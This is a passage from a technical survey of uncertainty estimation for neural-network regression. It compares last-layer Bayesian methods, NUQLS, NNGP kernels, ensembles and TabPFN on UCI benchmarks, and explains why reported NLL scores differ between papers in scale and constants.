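### Adding the earlier layers back

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) disagree about how much a last layer misses. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, hold that it understates epistemic uncertainty because it treats the earlier layers as known. The full empirical NTK accounts for those layers but is expensive, so they approximate it:

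1. For each training example, compute the last-layer features $\phi(x_i)$ and the gradient $e(x_i)$ of the output with respect to all the earlier weights.
2. Find the matrix $A$ that best predicts the gradients from the features, by minimising $\sum_i \|e(x_i)-A\phi(x_i)\|^2$.
3. Replace $e(x)$ with $A\phi(x)$ at every input. The full kernel $e(x)^{\top}e(x')+\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x')$ becomes $\phi(x)^{\top}(I+A^{\top}A)\,\phi(x')$.

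The result, which they call Rich-BLL, is a Bayesian last layer with a different prior covariance:

$$v(x) = \phi(x)^{\top}\Big[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^{\top}\Phi + (I+A^{\top}A)^{-1}\Big]^{-1}\phi(x).$$

The Rich-BLL prior covariance, $I+A^{\top}A$, is at least as large in every direction as $I$, the prior covariance of a plain last layer with $\tau^2=1$. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use this to prove that the variance of Rich-BLL is never below that of the plain last layer. With a single feature equal to 1 and $A^{\top}A=9$, the prior variance rises from 1 to 10. If the data term in the brackets is only 0.1, the posterior variance rises from 0.91 to 5. If the data term is 100, both posterior variances are about 0.01, so the correction matters mainly where the data provide little information.

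Once the matrix is known, inference takes no longer than for a plain last layer. Computing it requires a gradient for each training example, but a random 40% of the examples gave almost the same results as the full set. On five UCI datasets, averaged over 20 random seeds, the test NLLs were:

| Dataset | Plain last layer | Rich-BLL | Variational last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 |
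| Concrete | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Power | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Wine | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Rich-BLL beat the plain last layer on all five datasets. The Boston result is doubtful, because Rich-BLL did no better than the plain last layer in a second experiment in the same paper, where its NLL was 2.79 to 2.83 with between 30% and 90% of the data.

The differences were larger on unfamiliar inputs. In one test, the networks were trained only on red wines, then evaluated on how well their uncertainty distinguished red wines from white ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen white wine gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen red one. Rich-BLL scored 0.96 and the plain last layer 0.88.

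The wheel bandit tests uncertainty through decisions. At each step the system is given a random point in a disk and chooses one of five actions. One action is safe everywhere, while the others give large rewards only near the rim, which at the hardest setting is about 2% of the area. The system draws a possible reward for each action from its predictive distribution and takes the action with the highest draw, so a model with too little uncertainty stops exploring before it finds the large rewards. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best choices, expressed here as a percentage of a random policy's loss. At the hardest setting it was 21.8% for Rich-BLL and 55.8% for the plain last layer.

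### What the projection cannot recover

Rich-BLL still computes its variance from the last-layer features, so it cannot correct feature collapse. To see this, add a second input to the earlier two-weight model, so that $f(x_1,x_2) = w_2(w_1x_1+u\,x_2)$. Keep the single training point at $x_1=1$, with $x_2=0$, a target of 1.1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1. The trained weights are $w_1=w_2=1$ and $u=0$. The only feature is the hidden value $w_1x_1+u\,x_2$, which equals $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The epistemic variances are:

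| Method | At the training point (1, 0) | At (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain last layer | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rich-BLL | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Full empirical NTK | 0.10 | 25.1 |

The data contain no information about $u$. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $w_2x_2$, so the full kernel includes the resulting uncertainty, while both last-layer methods omit it.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues bound the error of their approximation using the distance between $A\phi(x)$ and the true gradients at the training and test inputs. In their networks, a few directions account for most of the kernel, which they take as a sign, though not proof, that the gradient errors are small at both sets of inputs. In the example, the projection is exact at the training point but off by 5 at the new one, so a good fit to the training gradients is weak evidence of a good fit at unfamiliar inputs.

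### The case that the last layer is enough

In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. In their theoretical argument, they compare the two kernels by free energy, which is the negative log marginal likelihood, so lower is better. They use a randomly initialised network and let the number of examples and the width of every layer grow in proportion.

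Both kernels can reach the lowest possible free energy, about 1.42 per example, when the layers have far more units than there are examples, but only the full kernel can when examples far outnumber units. A last layer with 100 features can match at most 100 arbitrary targets exactly, so with more targets than that, its free energy grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. Having far more examples than units is common in practice. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 final features and is usually trained on 1.28 million images.

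The full kernel's advantage disappeared after training. Wilson and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data, image data and UCI datasets, and used the trained network as the GP's prior mean. In the synthetic tests, the last-layer kernel had higher free energy than the full kernel at the start of training but lower free energy at the end. It also ended with lower free energy on the image and UCI datasets.

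Neither result is much evidence about error bars. The theorem assumes that the targets are independent standard Gaussian numbers, unrelated to the inputs, so there is nothing to learn from them. The value 1.42 is the NLL of predicting each target with a standard Gaussian. The theorem therefore compares how well the kernels represent noise.

The result after training follows largely from arithmetic. Once the network fits its training data, the fit term is close to zero for any kernel, so kernels differ mainly in their complexity penalty. The full kernel matrix is the last-layer matrix plus a contribution from the earlier layers, so at the same prior and noise variances its penalty can't be smaller than the last-layer penalty. A kernel of zero, which means no epistemic uncertainty, would score even better by this measure.

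The experiments are stronger evidence. Wilson and colleagues applied NUQLS, the sampling method described earlier, to all the weights and to the last layer alone. As before, they tuned the overall scale of the variance for calibration on validation data, separately for each version. The test NLLs on nine UCI datasets, with their variation over repeated runs, were:

| Dataset | All weights | Last layer |
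|---|---|---|
| Energy | −2.40 ± 0.21 | −2.56 ± 0.19 |
| Kin8nm | −0.80 ± 0.03 | −0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Protein | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Concrete | −0.32 ± 0.50 | −0.56 ± 0.22 |
| Naval | −2.55 ± 0.13 | −2.66 ± 0.17 |
| Power | −0.89 ± 0.02 | −0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Wine | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |
| Yacht | −1.56 ± 2.32 | −2.20 ± 1.21 |
| Song | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |

The last layer had the lower average on seven of the nine datasets, but the difference was clear only on the song dataset, where the comparison used three runs. RMSE and calibration error were also close throughout. On large models, the last layer needed much less time and memory. For a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews, it took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71, with no significant difference in how well the uncertainty identified wrong answers.

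### What could reconcile the two papers

The scale of the variance probably explains much of the disagreement. The theorem of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues holds when both methods have the same prior variance for the output weights. If the plain last layer instead has a prior variance equal to the largest eigenvalue of $I+A^{\top}A$, its posterior variance is at least as large as Rich-BLL's at every input. In their regression experiments, they choose the noise variance using validation data but describe no similar tuning of the prior variance.

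Wilson and colleagues do tune the scale on the UCI datasets, which removes any overall shortfall in the variance. Their noisy cubic example suggests there is one, since they multiplied the variance by 200 for the full network and by 2,000 for the last layer to get sensible bands. Both papers are therefore consistent with the last layer being overconfident until it is rescaled, and roughly adequate after that, at least near the data.

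The variational last layer supports this reading. It has no uncertainty in the earlier weights, yet it scored 0.95 on the wine test and had a regret of 24.4 on the hardest wheel bandit, close to Rich-BLL on both. Most of the plain last layer's shortfall on these tests may therefore come from how its prior and noise are set and how its features are trained. The evidence is indirect, because the bandit figure comes from the original paper on the variational method, which changes several things at once.

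A difference in the overall scale of the variances cannot explain the wine result, because multiplying every variance by the same number leaves the AUROC unchanged. Changing the prior variance while holding the noise variance fixed can change how the variances rank, but neither paper tested whether that would close the gap.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues include a noise variance, while the sampling method of Wilson and colleagues assumes no noise. The energy network in Wilson and colleagues' paper has 150 final features of full numerical rank and over 500 training examples, so without noise the data determine every output weight and the exact last-layer posterior has zero variance. The method gives useful error bars only because gradient descent stops before the weakest directions converge. Wilson and colleagues discuss this and argue that those directions contribute little to the predictions.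 Still, the error bars depend on the number of training steps, and they may differ from those of the standard last layer that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues criticise.

How a network's weights scale with its width may also matter. With ordinary random initialisation, the last layer and any weights between hidden layers contribute more to the kernel as the width grows, but the first layer does not. In a very wide network with a single hidden layer, the last-layer kernel is almost the whole kernel, so the two methods have to agree. The nine UCI networks of Wilson and colleagues all appear to use this ordinary scaling, and four of them have a single hidden layer. In the five deeper ones, the weights between hidden layers still contribute, so the two methods can differ at any width. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead use µP, a scaling that keeps every layer contributing as the width grows, so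 a last-layer kernel leaves out more. This explanation is also untested, and training can change the balance between layers in networks as small as these.

The choice of test inputs may be the most important difference for safety. All nine UCI comparisons by Wilson and colleagues use random splits, so the test cases resemble the training data and few lie in its gaps. Their image experiments do include unfamiliar inputs, and there the full network has a slight advantage. It separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones better than the last layer did on seven of eight tasks by one measure of uncertainty, and on six of eight by another. It was better at detecting wrong answers on familiar images on only three of eight tasks by either measure. The average differences were below 2% and the results have no error bars, so Wilson and colleagues reasonably describe the differences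 as minimal. But the full network's advantage on unfamiliar images agrees with the wine test and the two-input example.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. Their results make this plausible for inputs similar to the training data, but the two-input example shows that it does not hold in general. A more decisive experiment would apply the plain last layer, Rich-BLL and the full kernel to the same trained regression networks, with the prior and noise variances tuned separately for each method. It would then test each method on inputs from regions deliberately left out of the training data.

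## Results on the UCI regression datasets

Most comparisons of uncertainty methods for regression use the same few datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Hernández-Lobato and Adams turned ten of them into a standard benchmark in their 2015 paper on probabilistic backpropagation, a Bayesian training method. The UCI suite is small enough to compare sampling, ensembles and kernel methods directly. But most papers have changed the test procedure slightly, and these changes can affect the results as much as the choice of method.

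### The 2015 protocol

| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | Target | Test rows per split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 6 | Resistance of a hull | 31 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | House price | 51 |
| Energy | 768 | 8 | Heating load of a building | 77 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | Compressive strength | 103 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 11 | Taste score of a red wine | 160 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 8 | Position of a robot arm | 819 |
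| Power | 9,568 | 4 | Output of a power plant | 957 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 16 | Wear of a ship's turbine | 1,193 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 9 | Error of a predicted structure | 4,573 |
| Song | 515,345 | 90 | Release year | about 51,500 |

The procedure is to train on a random 90% of the rows, test on the other 10%, and do this for 20 different splits (five for protein, one for song). The network has a single hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, or 100 for the two largest datasets. The scores are the average RMSE and the average log-likelihood on the test rows, in the original units of the target. All the tables below give the NLL, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed.

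### Infinitely wide networks in 2020

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors in the Infinite-Width Limit*, gave infinitely wide networks their first broad test of this kind. They used exact GP regression with the NNGP kernel on eight of the datasets, leaving out protein and song. A validation set chose the activation, the depth (1, 4 or 16 hidden layers), the weight and bias variances, and the noise level. For comparison they ran a GP with the squared exponential kernel, usually called the RBF kernel, and took scores for dropout and deep ensembles from earlier papers. Each cell gives the RMSE, then the NLL:

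| Dataset | Dropout | Ensemble | RBF GP | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.90 / 2.40 | 3.28 / 2.41 | 3.24 / 2.63 | 3.07 / 2.65 |
| Concrete | 4.82 / 2.93 | 6.03 / 3.06 | 5.63 / 3.52 | 5.25 / 3.19 |
| Energy | 0.54 / 1.21 | 2.09 / 1.38 | 0.50 / 0.78 | 0.57 / 1.01 |
| Kin8nm | 0.08 / −1.14 | 0.09 / −1.20 | 0.07 / −1.11 | 0.07 / −1.15 |
| Naval | 0.00 / −4.45 | 0.00 / −5.63 | 0.00 / −10.07 | 0.00 / −10.01 |
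| Power | 4.01 / 2.80 | 4.11 / 2.79 | 3.82 / 2.94 | 3.61 / 2.77 |
| Wine | 0.62 / 0.93 | 0.64 / 0.94 | 0.64 / −0.78 | 0.57 / −0.98 |
| Yacht | 0.67 / 1.25 | 1.58 / 1.18 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.41 / 1.07 |

The NNGP had the lowest or joint lowest RMSE on five of the eight datasets but the lowest NLL on only two, power and wine, so its predictions compared better with those of other methods than its error bars did. Adlam and colleagues report that the NTK gave broadly similar results, but they give no figures for it.

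The older RBF kernel did about as well. Its NLL was clearly better than the NNGP's on energy and yacht, and almost the same on naval. The energy and naval datasets come from simulators, so their targets contain little or no noise. Scores on them mostly measure how well a method interpolates a smooth function, which is what a GP with a smooth kernel does best.

The wine scores for the two GPs look wrong. Their NLL is −0.98, while the neural networks all score above 0.9, and the GPs' slightly lower RMSE should not produce such a large gap. The cause may be a sign error, since 0.98 would fit with the other methods. It may also be that the wine dataset contains over 200 exact copies of earlier rows. A GP with very little noise can predict the copy of a training row almost perfectly and with near certainty, which gives a very high density and therefore a very low NLL. Either way, the wine result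 is poor evidence for GPs.

### NUQLS, ensembles, linearised Laplace and SWAG

Wilson and colleagues tested NUQLS, their ensemble of linearised networks, on nine of the datasets. They scaled the inputs and targets to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split each dataset into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Each ensemble had ten members, and the scores are averages over ten runs (three for the song dataset).

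| Dataset | NUQLS | Ensemble | Linearised Laplace | SWAG | Seconds, NUQLS | Seconds, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −0.32 | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.56 | 0.19 | 29 |
| Energy | −2.40 | −1.65 | −2.48 | −1.95 | 0.15 | 102 |
| Kin8nm | −0.80 | −0.91 | −0.78 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 74 |
| Naval | −2.55 | −1.76 | 25.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 97 |
| Power | −0.89 | −1.01 | 29.42 | −0.85 | 0.17 | 80 |
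| Protein | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 1.4 | 1,015 |
| Song | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 92 | 2,563 |
| Wine | 0.28 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 13 |
| Yacht | −1.56 | −2.03 | −2.73 | −2.57 | 0.16 | 40 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that NUQLS does as well as the other methods or better, but the NLL results support a weaker claim. The ensemble had the lowest average NLL on four datasets, NUQLS and linearised Laplace on two each, and SWAG on one. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but the ensemble's lead on the song dataset is not. The better argument for NUQLS is that it never failed badly, whereas linearised Laplace had an NLL of 29 on the power data despite a normal RMSE. An NLL that high is about what one would get if the stated standard deviations were an eighth of the true size.

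The ensembles in this study also had a higher RMSE on yacht (0.65, compared with 0.04 for the other three methods) and on energy (0.22, compared with about 0.05). Their members had a variance output and trained on the Gaussian NLL, while the network behind NUQLS trained on squared error. As described at the start, the Gaussian NLL gives less weight to points the network has not yet fitted, which may explain much of the gap. If so, the results partly reflect the difference in training loss as well as the difference in uncertainty method.

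The times also need correcting, because the NUQLS time appears to exclude training the network it starts from. On protein, NUQLS took 1.4 seconds and the ensemble 1,015, a ratio of about 750. One ensemble member took about 100 seconds, and the base network trained for the same number of passes through the data. If it took as long, NUQLS needed about 103 seconds in total and the ensemble about ten times that. The same estimate for song gives a factor of about seven. These savings are still large, and anyone who already has a trained network gets the full factor of 750 on protein.

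### Ensembles, dropout and variational inference in 2026

The baselines of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues give a more recent view of the standard methods. Where a method needed a network, they used two hidden layers of 50 units, and they averaged over 20 random seeds. They report only the NLL:

| Dataset | Ensemble | Dropout | SWAG | Mean-field variational | RBF GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.48 | 2.62 | 2.65 | 2.54 | 2.84 |
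| Concrete | 3.15 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 3.24 |
| Energy | 0.94 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Power | 2.75 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.77 | 2.89 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.97 |

The ensemble came first or second among these five methods on every dataset. Mean-field inference came first on concrete and second on Boston and power, although it cannot properly represent uncertainty between clusters of data. A random split puts few test points in those gaps, so this weakness has little effect on the results.

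Energy is the only dataset on which the methods differ by a wide margin, and even there their ranking differs between the papers. Dropout beat the ensemble by 1.21 to 1.38 in the table of Adlam and colleagues but lost by 1.80 to 0.94 here. Neither method's theory predicts this reversal. The papers used different training schedules and settings, which evidently affected the results more than the choice between dropout and an ensemble.

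A single network with a fixed noise level and no epistemic uncertainty also had an NLL of 0.93 on energy, about the same as the ensemble. On concrete, its NLL was 4.77, much worse than the ensemble's 3.15. A good score on one of these datasets therefore doesn't show that a method has any useful epistemic uncertainty.

### Sampling from the posterior

Sommer and colleagues compared their sampler, MILE, with the ensemble that supplies its starting points and with the slower sampler NUTS. The scores come from the experiments whose running times appeared earlier. They are averages over three splits, again with the RMSE first:

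| Dataset | Ensemble | NUTS | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.309 / −0.02 | 0.214 / −0.56 | 0.206 / −0.61 |
| Bikesharing | 0.251 / −0.39 | 0.242 / −0.63 | 0.236 / −0.65 |
| Concrete | 0.304 / 0.07 | 0.273 / −0.30 | 0.250 / −0.34 |
| Energy | 0.120 / −1.23 | 0.045 / −2.07 | 0.034 / −2.30 |
| Protein | 0.742 / 1.02 | 0.703 / 0.76 | 0.702 / 0.75 |
| Yacht | 0.081 / −1.62 | 0.083 / −2.67 | 0.033 / −2.86 |

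These gains over the ensemble are larger than most of the differences in the other studies. On energy and yacht the NLL fell by more than one, so the typical density at the observed target more than doubled. But much of that improvement comes from more accurate predictions. On energy, MILE cut the RMSE by a factor of 3.5. Dividing all errors and stated widths by 3.5 would lower the NLL by $\log 3.5$, or 1.26, with no change in calibration, and the actual fall was 1.07.

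NUTS on the yacht dataset, by contrast, had an RMSE no better than the ensemble's, but its NLL was lower by more than one. The improvement must come from parts of the predictive distribution other than the mean, for example from predicted widths that match the errors more closely.

### Why NLL values cannot be copied between papers

On the energy dataset, Wilson and colleagues report an NLL of −2.40 for NUQLS, while Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues report 0.75 for their last-layer method. The difference of 3.15 seems to come almost entirely from how the NLLs were calculated or reported, although a gap this large would normally mean that one method is far better.

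The NLL depends on the units of the target, because a density is a probability per unit. If $u = (y-m)/s$ is the target after subtracting its mean $m$ and dividing by its standard deviation $s$, then

$$\mathrm{NLL}_y = \mathrm{NLL}_u + \log s .$$

Changing the units of concrete strength from megapascals to kilopascals adds $\log 1000$, or 6.9, to the average negative log-likelihood. Wilson and colleagues divided the targets by their standard deviation, while Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues only subtracted the mean. The heating loads in the energy dataset have a standard deviation of about 10.1, so the change of units accounts for $\log 10.1$, or 2.31, of the difference between their results on that dataset.

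That leaves 0.84 to explain. The Gaussian NLL contains the constant $\tfrac12\log 2\pi$, about 0.92, which has no effect on training, so programs often leave it out. PyTorch, the software library that Wilson and colleagues used, omits it from its Gaussian loss by default. They don't say whether their scores include it, but one can test this from the RMSE. Suppose a method states the same standard deviation $\sigma$ everywhere. Its average NLL is

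$$\tfrac12\log 2\pi + \log\sigma + \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and the best choice, $\sigma = \mathrm{RMSE}$, gives $1.42 + \log \mathrm{RMSE}$. Without the constant, the best value is $0.50 + \log \mathrm{RMSE}$.

A paper by Arvanitis and colleagues shows that the formula works. They report an RMSE of 0.6598 for a linear model on the airfoil data, for which the formula with the constant gives 1.003. Their published NLL is 1.0032. For NUQLS the comparison looks like this:

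| Dataset | RMSE | Best NLL with the constant | Best NLL without it | Reported NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.047 | −1.64 | −2.56 | −2.40 |
| Kin8nm | 0.252 | 0.04 | −0.88 | −0.80 |
| Power | 0.244 | 0.01 | −0.91 | −0.89 |
| Wine | 0.789 | 1.18 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Each reported value is far below the best value with the constant and slightly above the best value without it. On all the other datasets except yacht, where the reported NLL varies widely between runs, it is also well below the best value with the constant. This is strong evidence that the reported values omit the constant, but not proof, because a method can score below that best value if its stated uncertainty is larger where its errors are larger. It would be a strange coincidence if NUQLS did so by nearly the same amount on such different datasets.

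Adding 2.31 and 0.92 to −2.40 gives 0.83, and the difference from the other paper's 0.75 is well within the variation between runs. The same two corrections, using each dataset's own standard deviation, change the NUQLS scores for power and wine to 2.87 and 0.99, compared with 2.78 and 1.00 for the last-layer method. On concrete, the corrected score is 3.42, compared with 3.10. This gap may be due to chance, and part of it may come from training on 70% of the rows instead of 90%, which no correction can undo.

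Similar scores can mislead in the same way. On energy, MILE has an NLL of −2.30, apparently slightly worse than the −2.40 of NUQLS. Both papers use standardised targets. But if the MILE score includes the constant, as the scores in the later paper by Arvanitis and colleagues do, the comparable figure for NUQLS is −1.48, and MILE is clearly better.

Comparing results across papers therefore requires knowing the scale of the targets, how each paper treats the constant, and the size of the training set. An RMSE is easier to convert, because one only has to multiply it by the standard deviation of the targets. NUQLS's RMSE of 0.047 on energy becomes 0.47, in line with the 0.50 and 0.57 that Adlam and colleagues found for the two GPs.

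### Small test sets and misleading error bars

The yacht test set has only 31 rows, so a single bad prediction can determine which method scores best. An error of five predicted standard deviations adds 12.5 to that row's NLL and 0.40 to the average, which is larger than many of the gaps between methods in the tables above.

Repeating the experiment with 20 random splits provides less information than 20 independent experiments would, because the splits all draw on the same 308 rows. Any two training sets share about 90% of their rows, and each row appears in about two of the test sets. The usual standard error is calculated as if the 20 results were independent, so it is too small. Nadeau and Bengio's 2003 correction makes it about 1.8 times as large for this protocol.

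Published error bars do not always measure the same thing. For RMSE on Boston, the table in Adlam and colleagues gives error bars of ±0.21 for the RBF GP and ±1.00 for the ensemble. They describe all the error bars as standard errors over 20 splits, but the ensemble's is probably a standard deviation, since dividing 1.00 by $\sqrt{20}$ gives 0.22, which is similar to the table's other error bars.

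Arvanitis and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over five runs, and for the linear model the standard deviation is 0.0000. A linear model's results would vary if the data changed between runs, so the five runs seem to share one split. If so, the error bars show how much the results depend on the random seed, but don't measure how much they would change with different test rows.

### Baselines that nobody tuned

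Researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into the baselines they compare it with, and Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal showed in 2018 that this had distorted results on the UCI suite. The original dropout experiments trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. Later papers copied those scores as a baseline but trained their own models to convergence. When Mukhoti and colleagues also trained dropout to convergence and tuned its settings, it matched or beat several methods that had been reported to improve on it.

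On the energy dataset, Gal and Ghahramani originally reported an RMSE of 1.66 for dropout. Adlam and colleagues use the tuned version's score of 0.54. But they take their ensemble scores from the original deep ensembles paper, which followed the older protocol of only 40 passes over the training data. The ensemble's RMSE on energy is 2.09, nearly four times that of tuned dropout, and undertraining is a more likely explanation than any weakness of ensembles.

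The problem persists in the 2026 comparison by Arvanitis and colleagues, which ran all the models without additional tuning. The deep ensemble did worse than a random forest on both datasets. Its RMSE on airfoil was 0.365, while an ensemble in earlier work by Sommer and colleagues reached 0.309. The networks and splits may differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the 2026 ensemble could have done better.

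### Calibration errors too small to compare

The methods differ even less in calibration error than in NLL. Wilson and colleagues report 36 calibration errors, for four methods on nine datasets, and 28 of them are 0.012 or lower. On the energy dataset, NUQLS has an error of 0.002 and the ensemble 0.004.

These numbers are suspiciously good. The energy test set has about 115 rows in this study, so even perfect calibration should leave an average gap of about 0.03. The scores are probably averages of squared gaps, for which chance alone gives about 0.0016. If the levels refer to central intervals, a method whose standard deviations are all 20% too small would score only about 0.007. Scores that are zero to two decimal places can therefore hide errors that would matter to a user.

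Wilson and colleagues also tuned SWAG, NUQLS and linearised Laplace for low calibration error on validation data, so the low test scores are even weaker evidence.

### Random splits and the case for simulated data

Because random splits make the test rows resemble the training rows, a method that predicts almost no epistemic uncertainty can still do well if it estimates the noise correctly.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 9 and the error in the fitted curve has a variance of 0.5. One method estimates both correctly. Another estimates a noise variance of 9.5 and no error in the curve. Both give the same predictive distribution, so they have the same NLL and the same calibration error on any test set. But the second method's confidence interval for the curve has zero width, and its estimates would not help in deciding where to collect more data.

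Real datasets cannot expose this error because they contain one noisy target per input and no record of the true curve. With simulated data, a researcher who chooses the function and the noise can draw a thousand new training sets, fit the method to each, and count how often its interval contains the true value at a given input. The researcher can also compare the method's noise estimate with the true noise at every input, instead of on average. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes argued for this kind of test in 2021 and pointed out that one method can have a better log-likelihood than another and still give worse intervals.

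The usual objection to invented test functions is that they are too simple or suit the method of whoever invented them. One answer is to fit a flexible model to a real dataset, treat that model as the truth, and simulate new targets at the real inputs. This keeps the awkward distribution of the inputs, although the simulated function will still resemble the model that produced it. The UCI suite remains useful for checking that a method works at all on real tables, but it is a poor way to rank methods that all pass this check.

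### Tabular foundation models

All the methods so far train a network separately for each dataset. A tabular foundation model trains once, on a very large number of artificial datasets, and then makes predictions for a new table without further training. The best-known example is TabPFN. Its second version, published in 2025, handles regression on tables with up to about 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

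The training works as follows:

1. A program invents a random rule that links some columns to others, and uses it to generate a table with inputs and targets.
2. It hides the targets of some rows.
3. The network receives the whole table, with the visible targets, and outputs a predictive distribution for each hidden target.
4. Its weights change so as to lower the NLL of the hidden targets.
5. The program repeats this with a new random rule, many millions of times.

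The user gives the model a real training table in place of the visible rows and new cases in place of the hidden ones. For regression, TabPFN divides the range of the target into many narrow bins and assigns a probability to each. The predicted distribution can therefore be skewed or have several peaks, unlike a single Gaussian.

This procedure is a form of Bayesian inference. Let $D$ be the visible part of a table and $q(y \mid x, D)$ the network's output. Training minimises the average of $-\log q(y \mid x, D)$ over all the tables the program can generate. Because the NLL is strictly proper, this average is lowest when $q$ is the true distribution of $y$ given $x$ and $D$. That is the posterior predictive distribution, where the prior is the distribution over the rules the program generates. A perfectly trained network would therefore average over functions as Bayes' rule requires, without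 computing a posterior over weights for the new dataset.

Arvanitis and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with MILE, an ensemble and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. MILE used networks with four hidden layers of 16 units and 1,000 posterior samples. Each cell again gives the RMSE, then the NLL, on standardised targets:

| Method | Airfoil | Bikesharing |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.365 / 0.18 | 0.288 / −0.46 |
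| CatBoost | 0.239 / 0.15 | 0.265 / −0.37 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.136 / −0.93 | 0.210 / −0.69 |
| MILE | 0.122 / −0.91 | 0.226 / −0.73 |

TabPFN's NLL was lower than the deep ensemble's by 1.11 on airfoil and 0.23 on bikesharing. Most of the lead on airfoil comes from accuracy, since the ensemble's RMSE was 2.7 times as large, and scaling both the errors and the predicted widths by that factor would raise the NLL by 0.99. The ensemble was also a weak baseline. TabPFN and MILE performed similarly, each with a slightly better NLL on one dataset. Two datasets with one split each are too few to show which is better, but TabPFN matched a carefully designed sampler without being trained on these tables.

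This is a reason for a practitioner with a small table to try TabPFN first. It needs no choice of architecture, learning rate or prior variance. But its prior is determined by the program that generated its artificial training tables, and the user can't easily inspect or change that prior. If a real problem follows a kind of rule that the program rarely produces, the error bars may be wrong in regions without data, and a random test split won't reveal this. The model also has to process the training table to make predictions, so prediction takes more compute as the number of rows grows.

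Later versions raise the size limit, with TabPFN-2.5, from November 2025, accepting up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Its developers report that it beats tuned tree-based models on TabArena, a larger and more varied benchmark than the UCI suite. However, TabArena scores regression by RMSE, so that result does not show whether the predictive distributions have improved. One variant also trains on real tables. Testing a model like this on public data such as the UCI suite is convincing only if the developers can show that the training set did not include the same tables.

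## Tests under distribution shift and in decisions

Testing whether a method's error bars widen on a new kind of input requires test data from outside the training range, or a task in which a system acts on its own uncertainty. Random splits cannot show this. Methods that perform similarly on random splits can differ greatly in these tests, and a method that does well in one kind of test may not do well in another.

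### Splits that withhold the middle of a range

In 2019 Foong and colleagues split the UCI datasets to create gaps like the one in the noisy cubic. For each input variable, they sorted the rows by that variable, withheld the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. A dataset with eight inputs therefore has eight such splits.

The table gives the NLL for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units on the two datasets where the new splits changed the results most. Full-covariance variational inference, unlike the mean-field version, allows correlations between all the weights.

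| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.12 | 104.5 | −5.48 | 260.3 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.82 | 100.2 | −5.79 | 385.3 |
| Full-covariance variational | 1.76 | 9.2 | −3.37 | −2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.82 | 6.5 | −6.40 | 15.7 |
| Original Laplace | 2.77 | 14.1 | −3.19 | −2.2 |

Mean-field inference and linearised Laplace had the same NLL on the random splits of the energy dataset. On the gap splits, mean-field inference did about as badly as a single network with no epistemic uncertainty, as expected from the limits on independent weights. An NLL of 100 corresponds to errors roughly 14 times the predicted standard deviation.

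Foong and colleagues conclude that only linearised Laplace did well on random splits and avoided catastrophic results on the gap splits. This is true relative to the other methods, but linearised Laplace's error bars were still much too narrow. A forecast that ignored the inputs and predicted the overall mean and spread of the targets for every row would score about 3.7 on energy and about −3 on naval, and every method in the table did worse on both gap tests. The two methods that came closest on naval had the worst scores on random splits, probably because their error bars were wide everywhere.

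On the other seven datasets, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace performed about equally well. For both methods, the NLL on wine was 0.97 on random splits and 0.96 on gap splits, so withholding a range does not always make the problem harder. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) gives one reason: if an input does not help predict the target, a gap in that input need not raise the uncertainty. It therefore creates gaps only in inputs that correlate strongly with the target. Averaging over all inputs also hides uneven results. On energy, mean-field inference's score had a standard error of 59, so one or two of the eight splits probably account for most of the failure.

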